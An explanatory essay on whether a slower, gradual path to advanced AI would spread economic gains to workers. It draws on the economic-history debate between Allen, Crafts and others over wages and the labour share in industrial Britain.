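# Can a slow, broadly shared path to advanced AI spread its gains? The industrial revolution as a test

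## What would a slow, broadly shared path to advanced AI be?

A slow, broadly shared path to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a possible future in which AI changes the economy over decades rather than a few years and leaves most people better off, including people who own no part of an AI company. Some economists, AI executives and governments hope that a slower change would spread the gains more evenly, because society would have longer to adjust. A policy of deliberately spreading an economic change over more time is called gradualism. The industrial revolution is a partial test of whether slower change spreads the gains, since Britain went through a comparable upheaval when steam power and machinery remade its economy in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

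### Two speeds, and who gets the proceeds

"Speed" can mean development pace, which is how quickly AI systems become more capable, or adoption pace, which is how quickly firms, workers and households put existing AI to use. A reviewer for the legal scholarship site Jotwell illustrates the difference. A company trains a new language model, which is development. Someone then builds a legal research tool on top of it, and law firms adopt the tool en masse, perhaps much later. Adoption can lag far behind development even when access is instant. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

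Distribution, meaning who receives what the technology produces, is a separate matter from either speed. People can gain from a technology through four channels:

- **Wages** go up if workers produce more and employers have to pay them for it.
- **Lower prices** make the same pay go further. Economists capture this channel and the previous one together in the real consumption wage, which is money wages divided by the prices of what workers buy.
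- **Ownership** brings in profits, whether people hold shares themselves or a pension or public fund holds them on their behalf.
- **Direct use** benefits people who, say, ask a free chatbot to explain a letter from the hospital, though no payslip or dividend records it.

The pace of change may affect how much flows through these channels, but it can't be the whole explanation. US productivity grew quickly from 1947 to 1973, by roughly 3 percent a year, and wages and living standards rose quickly for the vast majority of Americans, which Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, credits to the institutions of the time. The Economic Policy Institute, a labour-aligned think tank, likewise blames sluggish pay mostly on policies that weakened workers' bargaining position, rather than on technology, in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening*. Workers' share of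 American income had already reached a record low before any AI boom, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*. Early industrial Britain changed slowly by modern standards, yet it had decades in which output per worker rose while real wages barely did, a period the economic historian Robert Allen named Engels' pause.

### One firm in numbers

An invented bookkeeping firm shows how the same machine can lead to quite different divisions of income. The firm's ten bookkeepers earn $40,000 each and prepare 1,000 sets of accounts a year, which it sells at $600 a set. The example ignores all costs other than wages, including software. Wages therefore take $400,000 of the firm's $600,000 income, so the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers rather than owners, is two thirds.

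Now the owner installs a program that does half the work, and dismisses five people. This is displacement, the loss of work or pay when a machine or program takes over tasks that people did. Labour productivity, or output per worker, doubles, but pay for the remaining five stays the same. Later the firm starts selling tax advice, which it never had time to do before, and hires three advisers who are each paid $40,000 and bring in $60,000. Then rival firms buy the same program, and competition lowers the price of a set of accounts to $400.

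| Stage | Income | Wages | Left for the owner | Labour share | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | $600,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | 67% | 10 |
| Program does half the work | $600,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 | 33% | 5 |
| Firm adds tax advice | $780,000 | $320,000 | $460,000 | 41% | 8 |
| Rivals push down the price | $580,000 | $320,000 | $260,000 | 55% | 8 |

New tasks restore part of what displacement took away. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, calls this the reinstatement effect and gives telephone operators and software designers as historical examples. The price cut saves the firm's clients $200,000 a year. It also raises the labour share from 41 to 55 percent, but only because profit shrank, and workers earn no more than before.

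Employment also depends on whether customers buy more of a thing once its price falls. If clients ordered 2,000 sets at the lower price, the firm would need all ten bookkeepers again. It would need fewer if demand were fairly fixed. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) illustrates this with four checkout kiosks and one overseer replacing four cashiers, which raises productivity and cuts employment.

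The labour share can also mislead in the other direction. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models an extreme case in which the US labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that total output in this case ends up about 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is roughly 0.60, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned anyway. But workers in cognitive occupations, which consist mostly of thinking and desk work, lose income while others gain, and making up their loss would take about 9 percent of GDP.

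### Why a slower change might spread the gains

The first argument for taking longer is that reallocation, the movement of displaced workers into other occupations, is much less painful when it can happen through the ordinary turnover of generations than when it has to happen at once. Tabarrok observes that a retiring accountant need not retrain as a nurse if a young person picks nursing over accounting. This helps only if other occupations are hiring. It is also slow. If careers last forty years and ages are evenly spread, roughly one worker in forty retires each year, so an occupation that stops hiring shrinks by a quarter in ten years but only by a twentieth in two. At that rate, the invented firm's loss of half its bookkeepers would take twenty years to absorb. Tabarrok concedes that retirement and entry would do little by 2030 but argues that they matter over a decade.

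More time also lets institutions adapt. Taxes, schools, unemployment insurance and wage bargaining all change slowly, and legislation most of all. Amodei (2026) complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can go from a toy to something transformative in the years the US Congress may need to pass a law. (Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.) Legislators already have many ideas to consider; Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven in *Economic Policy for AGI*, written for Google DeepMind. But institutions may not use the extra time well. American policymakers had years to help workers who lost jobs to robots and foreign trade, and Tawil judges that they failed to shield, retrain or compensate those workers effectively.

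Whether the gains spread also depends on competition. Cheaper production raises profits, lowers prices or does some of both, and in the bookkeeping example, competitors with the same program turned the profit into savings for clients. Competitors need time to raise money, hire and copy, so a leading firm that improves its product faster than they can follow keeps its margin. Slower development gives them a chance to catch up, whereas slower adoption on its own mostly deprives a newcomer of customers.

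The argument is that a slow, broadly shared path would spread the gains because workers would move to other jobs before their old ones vanish, the public would secure some claim on the new income, and competition would pass much of the rest to buyers. Besides time, the first step requires vacancies, the second political will, and the third an open market.

### Why delay might do the opposite

The argument against a slow path begins with the benefits of AI that people go without while they wait. Amodei favours a slower pace, but he acknowledges this drawback plainly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. He adds that a country which declines to build the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers.

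For more ordinary gains, the bookkeeping firm illustrates what is lost through delay. Suppose a rule keeps the program out for another year, in a market where competition would otherwise have brought the price down to $400. Clients pay $200,000 more than they would have, and five bookkeepers keep $200,000 in wages, so the money is transferred from one group to the other. The loss is whatever those five people would have produced in other jobs, which is close to nothing if there are no other jobs. Both the loss from delay and the case for it therefore depend on whether the bookkeepers could find other work, which is one reason the two sides often fail to address each other's arguments.

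Delay can also entrench whoever is ahead. A pause that applies to everyone keeps the leader in the lead, and a licensing rule that only large companies can satisfy makes that lead permanent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan argues that many proposed defences against superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) require concentrating corporate and government power. He also thinks that restricting who may hold powerful AI makes the eventual shocks more sudden. If he is right, delay removes the competition that was supposed to spread the gains.

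This directly contradicts the claim that a slower pace lets rivals in, and probably neither view is right in every case. Rivals can still enter when change is slow because factories, offices and habits take time to rearrange, but they could well be shut out when it is slow because a regulator has limited who may take part. Proposals to slow AI differ a good deal on this point.

### Predicting a slow path, choosing one, expecting a fast one

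People who speak of gradual AI often mean a forecast rather than a policy. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make the best-known forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They find limits on the speed of all four stages of the process: invention (new AI methods), innovation (products built on them), adoption (people's decisions to use the products) and diffusion (the wider changes in organisations, laws and norms). A model that answers well most of the time may still be too unreliable to sell for serious work. Users also have to learn the product, firms have to reorganise around it, and regulators have to decide what it may do.

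Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they say a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone less confident in their view. Since rapid technical progress would not refute the forecast, the main test is data on how much AI is actually used. They say they are more likely to be wrong if there is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. Narayanan (2026) repeats that reservation in *What will be left for us to work on?*, though he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

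Jason Crawford (2024), writing for Roots of Progress, draws a similar forecast from the history of engines and guesses that the transition to AI "will take decades." He recounts that Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Factories took more than fifty years to make wide use of engines, and ships and railways took about a hundred. Two hundred years later, farmers were still ploughing with horses. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a mill wheel. It also burned so much coal that it was economical mainly at coal mines, and it was far too heavy to move itself. Railways even increased the number of horses for a while, because people needed them to carry goods from the station to the door. Electric motors took about half a century to transform factories, partly because owners had to redesign the whole building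 to benefit.

Crawford's examples mix slow development with slow adoption. Early engines were heavy and used a lot of fuel, which were problems of development, while factory layouts were a problem of adoption. In 2024 he listed memory, planning and fact-checking among the things AI lacked, and he expected them to come with time. If AI now develops much faster than steam did, only slow adoption would still delay its effects. That could be enough to keep the path slow, but the case is weaker than the two centuries of continued horse use suggest.

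Neither forecast guarantees that the gains will be shared. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the downsides of AI, such as inequality, to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies. They also don't want to slow AI down. Narayanan urges governments to promote diffusion, which would speed up adoption.

Other people would choose a slower path, for different reasons. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He wants work on preventing risks to have time to keep up, and the risks he lists include loss of control and bioterrorism as well as economic disruption. He says progress will still seem fast, so his slower path might be quicker than anything Crawford has in mind.

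Others expect AI to advance quickly whatever anyone prefers. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports that Korinek thinks fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is less definite, writing in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that AI able to do all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose caution Crawford had cited in 2024, is between the camps. He expects a hard adjustment but no mass unemployment, according to *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The scenarios that Korinek and colleagues model vary widely. By 2030, AI adds less than half a percentage point to US growth in the modest scenario, while in the extreme one growth reaches 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers has no job.

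### AI in late 2026, and the comparison with industrial Britain

The most capable AI models of late 2026, called frontier models, include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196* that in November the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. According to Amodei, AI writes most of the code at the major AI companies. Judges also compared the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, with that of humans on 220 professional tasks, drawn from a set that took experts about seven hours each on average. They rated the model's work as good as or better than the human's 83 percent of the time. Tawil contrasts that result with a test of messier work, built on freelance projects that take a person several days, where the best system in March matched human quality on about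 4 percent of projects. Newer models have since replaced both systems. Physical work is a separate matter, and Kishtainy points out that much of the economy consists of jobs like cutting hair and soothing toddlers.

Economists compare AI to the industrial revolution because AI looks like a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across most of the economy and keeps improving, and steam was the first such technology of the industrial age. The industrial revolution also left a long record of what happened to people whose work was taken over by machines. Kishtainy describes hand-loom weavers in Manchester who worked eighteen-hour days as their wages collapsed, and notes that British wages began to keep up with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Optimists emphasize that wages eventually rose, while pessimists emphasize how long it took.

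Some doubt that the comparison holds. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze the arguments of guests on a long-running technology podcast, and found that the dispute over jobs depends on whether AI continues past patterns or breaks from them. Optimists rely on the record of new jobs replacing old ones. Some pessimists reply that machines can now do mental work, which earlier generations moved into to escape automation. Others worry more about who gains. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio, for instance, both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread widely or concentrate, and whether displacement corrects itself without deliberate policy.

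## Did British workers share in the gains of the industrial revolution?

British workers eventually gained from the industrial revolution, but economic historians still argue about how long that took and whether owners' share of national income grew in the meantime. Much of the argument is about measurement, because no office in 1800 published national accounts or a cost of living index. Historians reconstruct both from tax returns, estate accounts and scattered records of wages and prices. Two careful historians can start from the same money wages and reach opposite conclusions about workers' share of national income.

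### Allen's evidence for a pause

*Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) compares estimates of British output with the wage index from Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, wages grew faster, rising by 123 percent while output per worker rose by 90 percent. Allen's growth rates by period, in percent a year, show more exactly when wages lagged.

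| Period | Output per worker | Real wage | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 | 0.89 |

On these figures, wages grew faster than output before 1800 and again after 1860. The pause was most pronounced from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker rose by about a fifth and the average real wage did not rise. Wages began to rise after 1830, but more slowly than output.

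Allen estimated who received the difference by multiplying the average real wage by the number of workers, and the average rent by the area of farmland. He subtracted both from national output and counted the rest as profit. Labour's share fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to around half in the mid-nineteenth, and regained its old level only around 1900. Capital's share rose from 20 percent to over 40 percent. The rate of profit, which is profit divided by the value of the capital stock, rose from near 10 percent to over 20 percent.

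This method treats profit as whatever remains, so any error in the figures for wages or output ends up in it. Profit here also covers much more than mill owners' earnings, since it includes house rents, railway income and whatever business owners made beyond a normal salary.

### Crafts's re-estimate

In 2015, Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published new annual estimates of British output and a GDP deflator, an index of the prices of everything the economy makes. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts used both, neither of which Allen had in 2009, to repeat the comparison in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2020). He first corrected the best-known number, the 46 percent growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1840. Allen's own method gives 39 percent, and the newer data give 38.4 percent. The 12 percent figure for real wage growth comes from Feinstein's original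 price index, but Allen did most of his calculations with a revised index that gives 18 percent. Using 39 and 18 percent reduces the gap between output and wage growth from 34 percentage points to about 21, without any change to Allen's method.

Crafts is struck most by how little growth there was to share. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by 15.9 percent and the real consumption wage by 11.6 percent. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and its contribution peaked after 1850. Crafts wants to explain why such famous inventions did so little for productivity, rather than why the rich kept the proceeds. Crafts published the final version in *Oxford Economic Papers* in 2022 with the same conclusion.

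His figures still show a long lag in living standards, which readers who cite him against Allen tend to overlook. The real consumption wage was 9.3 percent above its 1770 level in 1790 and 14.3 percent above it in 1830. It therefore grew by less than 5 percent in forty years, while output per worker rose by about 20 percent. By 1850, wages had closed most of that gap.

The sharper disagreement concerns the division of income. The table gives each author's estimates as percentages of national income.

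| Year and author | Labour | Land | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800, both | 55.8 | 18.3 | 25.9 |
| 1840, Allen | 49.0 | 12.5 | 38.5 |
| 1840, Crafts | 59.2 | 12.5 | 28.3 |
| 1860, Allen | 44.4 | 8.5 | 47.1 |
| 1860, Crafts | 60.2 | 8.5 | 31.3 |

Crafts took both the starting point and the land rents from Allen, so their estimates differ only in the split between labour and profit. In Crafts's version, profits also rose, from 17.2 percent of income in 1770 to 31.3 percent in 1860, but at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 21.8 to 8.5 percent. He calls this a redistribution "between vieux riche and nouveau riche". Workers' share fell from 61.0 percent in 1770 to 55.8 percent in 1800, then recovered. If the term Engels' pause is to describe the labour share at all, he would apply it to those decades, when the decline was shorter and shallower than economists had supposed.

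### How the choice of price index reverses the result

Let *w* be the money wage, *L* the number of workers, *p* the price level of what the economy produces and *Y* real output. Total wages are then *wL* and national income is *pY*, so the labour share is *wL/pY*, which rearranges to (*w/p*) ÷ (*Y/L*), or the real product wage divided by output per worker. Given the share in one year, the share in any other year follows:

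**later share = starting share × (growth factor of the real product wage ÷ growth factor of output per worker)**

Crafts's indices set 1770 at 100, so the growth factor from 1780 to 1840 is the 1840 figure divided by the 1780 figure. Output per worker rises from 104.0 to 143.9, a factor of 1.384, and the real product wage rises from 97.0 to 139.8, a factor of 1.441. His labour share for 1780 is 56.8 percent, so the implied share for 1840 is 56.8 × 1.441 ÷ 1.384, or about 59 percent. Using the real consumption wage instead, which rises from 105.2 to 127.1, gives about 50 percent. The table also shows the result for Allen's headline figures, using the same starting share.

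| Figures used | Growth in wages, 1780–1840 | Growth in output per worker | Labour share in 1840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen's headline figures | 12% | 46% | 44% |
| Crafts's data, consumption wage | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Crafts's data, product wage | 44% | 38% | 59% |

The last two rows use the same money wages and the same output. Only the price index differs, and it turns a fall of seven percentage points into a rise of two. (Allen's own series has 49 percent for 1840 rather than 44, partly because he calculated it with his revised price index.)

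The base year also matters, though less. From 1770 to 1840, the real product wage rose by 39.8 percent and output per worker by 43.9 percent, so the labour share fell slightly, from 61.0 to 59.2 percent. Crafts writes that product wages rose by 65.3 percent between 1780 and 1850, but his table shows that this rise is measured from 1770.

The two indices diverge because Britain's main products became cheaper much faster than the things its workers bought. Suppose a cotton worker earns 10 shillings a week making cloth that sells for 20 shillings. A new machine doubles the amount of cloth, competition halves its price, and the wage stays the same. The week's cloth still sells for 20 shillings, so the worker still receives half. The wage now buys twice as much cloth, but if the worker spends it mostly on bread, and the price of bread has not changed, the family eats no better than before.

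In that example, the gains go to the buyers of cloth, and many of Britain's buyers were abroad. The price of British exports relative to imports fell from an index of 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840, so Britain had to export far more to pay for the same imports. Part of the gain from mechanisation therefore went to foreign customers, which is how British workers could keep their share of national income while their living standards lagged behind output.

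Crafts is right that the labour share should be calculated with the product wage, but this doesn't fully answer Allen, who had anticipated the objection. Allen divided money wages by national income in money, which requires no price index, and found that the labour share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. Crafts's formula reduces to the same ratio, because the GDP deflator appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. Both men also took their money wages from Feinstein, so most of the remaining disagreement must come from their estimates of national income in money. Allen adapted older figures by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, while Crafts used Broadberry's.

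The other evidence mostly supports Crafts. He points out that Allen's later work, based on tables compiled at the time that list families by class and income, puts the labour share at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846. A separate estimate for 1856 is 57.8 percent. Among the series Crafts compares, only Allen's from 2009 has a long, steep decline.

Business records don't settle the disagreement over profit rates. Crafts estimates a rate of 16.9 percent for 1860, while Allen's estimate passed 20 percent by the middle of the century. Wool and worsted firms made 12 to 16 percent on their capital in the 1850s, which seems closer to Crafts's figure. Allen replies that about half of that capital was credit to customers, and that buildings and machines earned more than 20 percent.

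### More optimistic wage series

Some historians think money wages or prices need more revision than either man allows. In the economic historian Gregory Clark's series, real consumption wages rose by 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, which would be more than the growth in output per worker. In Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's series, they rose by 35.0 percent, slightly less than output per worker.

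Clark's result depends largely on a new index of consumer prices. Allen (2007), in *Pessimism Preserved*, examined the sources behind Clark's index and Feinstein's, and judged that many of Clark's changes made the index worse. He built a third index from the best parts of each, and it was much closer to Feinstein's. Allen also objects to Clark's output figures. Clark raised the estimate of national income in 1801, and so lowered estimated growth after that date, because he believed that landlords had evaded more income tax than Deane and Cole allowed for. His evidence was rents on charity land, but these were rents on new lettings, which were well above what most tenants were paying during the inflation of the Napoleonic Wars. Three contemporaries estimated national income around 1801 at between £204 million and £243 million, a range that includes Deane and Cole's £232 million. Allen adds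 that using Clark's wage figures would make the pause milder but would not remove it.

Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the wages of Clark or of Humphries and Weisdorf to Allen's. He doesn't argue the point at length, but his conclusion hardly depends on it, because their faster wage growth would only raise his estimate of the labour share. Even with Allen's wages, which most favour the pessimistic case, the labour share does not fall over the first half of the nineteenth century.

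Most wage series start from a day's pay and assume that people worked 250 days a year. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) avoids guessing the number of days by using 6,800 payments to Englishmen hired by the year between 1260 and 1850, and adding the value of their board and lodging. It estimates that the labour share fell below 60 percent during early industrialisation and rose back to 65 percent by its end. Humphries and Weisdorf see this as support for "a more nuanced version" of Engels' pause.

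The method has its own weak points. Humphries and Weisdorf's sample includes coachmen and footmen as well as farmhands. Annual hiring was also in decline, and by 1871 only 16 percent of hired farm workers were annual servants. Humphries and Weisdorf assume that a day labourer could earn about as much in a year as an annual servant, though the trend hardly changes when they allow for a difference. They also value board and lodging as a fixed basket of goods, so that part of a worker's pay never loses purchasing power when food becomes expensive, and food was very expensive during the Napoleonic Wars.

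Among estimates since 2022, those of Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) in *When Did Growth Begin?* support the view that productivity grew slowly. They find that it grew by about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. The later rate is roughly half a percent a year, close to Crafts's figures for TFP. They accept that real wages stagnated, but attribute this to rapid population growth rather than to capital's gains. Their baseline wage series is Clark's for building labourers, which stagnates through the eighteenth century and rises sharply after 1800. But they infer productivity from wages and population by assuming that employers paid workers what an additional worker added to output, so their method can't test whether owners were taking more than before.

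### What wages leave out

A rise in the average wage can overstate families' gains if more people are out of work or each wage has to support more children. Feinstein adjusted his earnings figures for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. After these adjustments, the standard of living of a typical working-class family was less than 15 percent higher in the 1850s than in the 1780s. The unadjusted earnings that Crafts uses rise by about 42 percent between 1780 and 1850. The two estimates also use different price indices, so the adjustments explain only part of the gap.

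Working time matters at least as much. Humphries and Weisdorf divided annual pay by the daily rate to estimate how many days people worked. Their estimate rises from under 150 days a year in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the industrial revolution. They conclude that workers probably achieved their gains by working more days a year. If, for illustration, the working year lengthened from 280 to 320 days between 1780 and 1840, a 35 percent rise in annual pay would be a rise of only 18 percent in pay per day. Humphries and Weisdorf's estimate of days worked is indirect, so errors in either wage series would distort it. However, the historian Hans-Joachim Voth used court records instead of wages and estimated a working year of up to 330 days.

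Longer hours also affect the measure of output per worker. Allen did not adjust for them, and he grants that some of the rise may have come from harder work. If so, machinery and better methods contributed less to growth than the output figures suggest, and there was less of a gain to share.

Men's wages also give little information about the work of women and children. Humphries and Weisdorf find that before the nineteenth century an unskilled man's pay could not support a couple and three children at what historians call a respectable standard of living, which includes some meat, fuel and decent clothing. Families needed other earnings to reach it. Men's wages alone cannot show whether a household became better off because the father's pay rose or because a child went to work earlier.

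Working conditions are even harder to put a price on. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) follow the historian E. P. Thompson in stressing that mechanisation drove textile workers into unhealthy factories, where employers watched them closely and left them little control over their work. If mills had to pay people extra to accept these conditions, that extra pay appears in the statistics as a gain. Living conditions raise a similar problem. Allen notes that Britain built its industrial cities cheaply.

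Some economic historians doubt that such costs outweighed the gains. In *English Workers' Living Standards During the Industrial Revolution*, Lindert and Williamson (1983) allowed for health and the environment and still found larger material gains after 1820 than earlier optimists had claimed. They did not dispute the pessimists' view of 1750 to 1820, and they agreed that inequality and social disorder grew after 1820. Feinstein's much gloomier estimates, published fifteen years later, used new data on earnings and prices.

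An average for manual workers can understate workers' gains because it misses people who left manual work. Crafts cites figures in which lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6 percent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. Allen included salaried and self-employed people in his average by adding a constant 14 percent to manual earnings, so his wage growth would not reflect such a shift.

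### The dispute in the debate about AI

Economists who worry about AI have relied heavily on the pessimistic figures. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey used Allen's figures, in which output per worker grew 46 percent and wages 12 percent, a ratio of 3.8. He presented the industrial revolution as a warning, in which wages stagnated, profits surged and workers waited a long time to benefit. Crafts puts the ratio at 1.6 for 1770 to 1840, and says that economists who want a historical case of rapid automation badly damaging the labour share "must look elsewhere". Acemoglu and Johnson also apply the period to AI, but they rely less on national averages. They point out that cotton weavers' real wages failed to rise for decades while cotton became one of Britain's largest industries, and Crafts does not dispute that weavers suffered.

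*Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* takes the opposite view, arguing that workers' long wait to share in the gains from early machinery is at best contested and perhaps a myth. It was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours faster adoption of technology. ITIF was responding to the writer James Pethokoukis, himself an optimist about technology, who feared that politicians would slow AI down if its gains took as long to reach workers as those of early machinery.

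ITIF's reply is strongest where it draws on Crafts for the steady labour share and slow productivity growth, but it is less careful elsewhere. It quotes Lindert and Williamson without mentioning that their article dates from 1983, before Feinstein's revisions, and it gives Crafts's period as 1820 to 1870 when his tables run from 1770 to 1860. It attributes the phrase "Engels' pause" to Engels and treats his politics as grounds for suspicion, though Allen coined the phrase and the numbers behind it come from modern economic historians. It also lists war debts and bad harvests among the things pessimists ignore, though these could explain why living standards stagnated and are not evidence that they rose.

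ITIF's main economic argument is that competition forced firms with new machinery to cut their prices, so owners could not keep the gains for long. The fall in cotton prices supports this. But lower prices help workers only to the extent that they buy the goods, and a family that spent most of its income on food gained little from cheap cloth. The same question arises if AI makes software and legal advice cheap while rent and childcare cost as much as ever.

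In Crafts's version, the change was gradual and workers kept roughly their share of income, yet they gained very little for about forty years. This weakens the case that gradual change spreads the gains by itself. It is also poor evidence for warnings about fast automation, because Britain had no fast automation before 1830.

### What both sides accept

According to the encyclopedia on Econlib, an economics website, economists disagree about when workers became better off, but none seriously doubts that they did. Pessimists see no marked improvement until the 1840s or 1850s. Most optimists date the improvement to the 1810s or 1820s, or earlier.

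Allen and Crafts agree on more than their dispute over the labour share suggests. In both sets of figures, the real consumption wage grew more slowly than output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and workers' pay broadly kept up with what they produced from the middle of the century. Both also find that profits took a much larger part of national income in 1860 than in 1770, and landowners a much smaller one. Neither treats the average as every worker's experience. Crafts thinks that workers as a whole kept their share, but he calls the effect of mechanisation on some of them "devastating", with handloom weavers as his chief example.

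## Why did British wages lag, and what ended the lag?

Economic historians have blamed the slow growth of British wages on a shortage of capital, a surge in population, expensive food and workers' lack of power. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different conclusions about whether a slower industrial revolution would have left workers better off. It would have helped them if machines arrived faster than the country could equip people to use them, but made them poorer if machines kept wages from falling.

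### Profits paid for the machines

Allen explains the lag with a model of the whole economy, adapted from Robert Solow's 1956 growth model. Output depends on land, capital and "effective" labour, which is the number of workers multiplied by an index of how much technology raises each worker's productivity. Each year the capital stock loses 2.4 percent to wear and gains whatever the country invests. Employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to output, and the returns to capital and land are set in the same way.

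Solow assumed that a country saves a fixed fraction of its income. Allen assumes that only owners save, because surviving household budgets show that workers on average saved nothing. He estimates that capitalists saved 19.6 percent of their profits and landowners 13.8 percent of their rents, which gives

**investment = (0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share) × national income**

The division of income therefore affects growth, and growth in turn affects the division of income.

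The model also needs capital and labour to be poor substitutes. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between them at about 0.2 in 1810. At that value, if capital becomes 1 percent scarcer relative to effective labour, its return rises by about 5 percent relative to the pay of effective labour. Owners' income then rises by about 4 percent relative to workers' income, even though owners have relatively less capital. Allen argues that the elasticity was low because every new industrial job required housing and streets, whatever the wage, and because most trades had only one practical way of working. In the 1760s, for example, English and Indian weavers used similar looms although English wages were much higher.

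After 1800, technology began to raise the effectiveness of each worker by 1.3 percent a year, up from 0.4 percent. Capital did not keep up, so it became scarce, and profits rose while wages lagged. Owners saved the same fraction of a larger income, so investment rose. With Allen's income shares, the formula gives investment of 7.6 percent of national income in 1800 and 9.3 percent in 1840. By mid-century, capital was growing as fast as effective labour, and wages then rose with productivity.

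Allen ran the model from 1770 to 1913, and it reproduced the stagnation of wages, their later rise, and the doubling of the profit rate between 1800 and 1840. He had chosen the rate of technical progress to match output, so the match on output is not evidence for the model, but he had not set the timing of the change in wages. When he let productivity grow only at its pre-industrial rate, the economy in the model did not grow and inequality did not change. When he held population constant, wages rose almost in step with output, without the period of stagnation.

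The model is less independent of the dispute over labour's share than this suggests. To find the elasticity, Allen set labour's share at 68 percent in 1770 and 58 percent in 1860. Crafts estimates 61 percent and 60 percent, so the same procedure applied to his figures would give different parameters and leave less for the model to explain. The saving mechanism suffers too. With Crafts's shares, the investment formula gives 7.6 percent in 1800 and 7.3 percent in 1840, although actual investment rose to about 11 percent of output. (Allen estimated the saving rates from his own shares, so new estimates would differ somewhat.)

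If Allen is right, slower technological change would have let capital keep pace and shortened the lag. But in the simulation where inequality stayed flat, it did so because productivity barely grew, and nobody became richer. More capital would have raised wages sooner without holding back growth, whether it came from foreign lenders, public investment or workers who could afford to save.

### More people to equip and feed

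The population grew by about 0.36 percent a year between 1700 and 1770, and by 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820. Crafts calculates how the faster growth would have affected wages in the pre-industrial economy. In that economy, the population could grow by just under 0.5 percent a year without lowering wages, and each additional 1 percent of people cut wages by about 0.7 percent. By 1820 the population was about 35 percent larger than it would have been if it had grown at that limit. In the earlier economy, this would have cut wages by about a quarter (0.7 × 35 ≈ 25), but they actually rose by 11.6 percent.

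*The Race Between Population and Technology* (Crafts and Mills, 2020) tests the idea with a model of England from 1570 to 1850. In the model, wages fall as population rises, and births and deaths respond to wages. Crafts and Mills estimate that the population growth the economy could absorb without wages falling rose from 0.4 percent a year before 1760 to 1.5 percent afterwards. Actual population growth peaked at 1.5 percent around the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815. Much of the surge came from causes outside the model, as people married younger and fewer died of smallpox and typhus.

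Crafts and Mills calculate that without those outside causes, real wages would have grown by 1.15 percent a year between 1780 and 1840 and about doubled over the sixty years. Wages actually grew by 0.15 percent a year, or about 9 percent in total. In their simulation of the population surge without the industrial revolution, wages fall to 12 percent of their 1780 level by 1840. They do not take that figure literally, because people would have married later or died in greater numbers long before wages fell so far.

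The doubling of wages is also hard to take literally. Wages would have had to grow about twice as fast as output per worker actually did. The equations allow this because they tie wages directly to population. Crafts and Mills warn that the equations ignore any effect of population on invention, and they prefer to treat the simulations as reference points rather than confident predictions.

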